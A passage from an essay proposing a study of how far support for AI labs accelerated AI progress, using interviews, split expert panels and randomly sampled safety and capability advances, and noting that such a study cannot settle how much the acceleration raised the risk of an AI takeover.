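The researchers could then interview about a hundred early employees, investors and rivals, including people who refused to help the labs. Two panels would estimate the speed-up from the same evidence, one of people with shares or close friends in the labs and the other of people with neither. If the panels' estimates still differed widely, the evidence would not have been enough to overcome their biases.

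To estimate the benefits, researchers could trace perhaps twenty safety methods developed at the labs. For each, they would ask who else was working on the idea, when another group would probably have finished it, and whether any developer now uses it. They should choose the methods at random from a long list, because the labs would suggest their successes. Doing the same for twenty advances in capabilities would keep the researchers from assuming that only the harmful inventions would have happened anyway.

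With enough cooperation, such a study might narrow the estimates of acceleration, which now run from days to years, to a range of several months. It could also show which safety methods came sooner because of the labs.

The study could not show how much risk each lost month added, or how much those methods will reduce the chance of a takeover. Both depend on how hard it is to align an AI much more capable than people, and nobody has yet built one to test the methods on. Two researchers could therefore agree on all the dates and dollar amounts in the study and still disagree about whether the support raised the risk.
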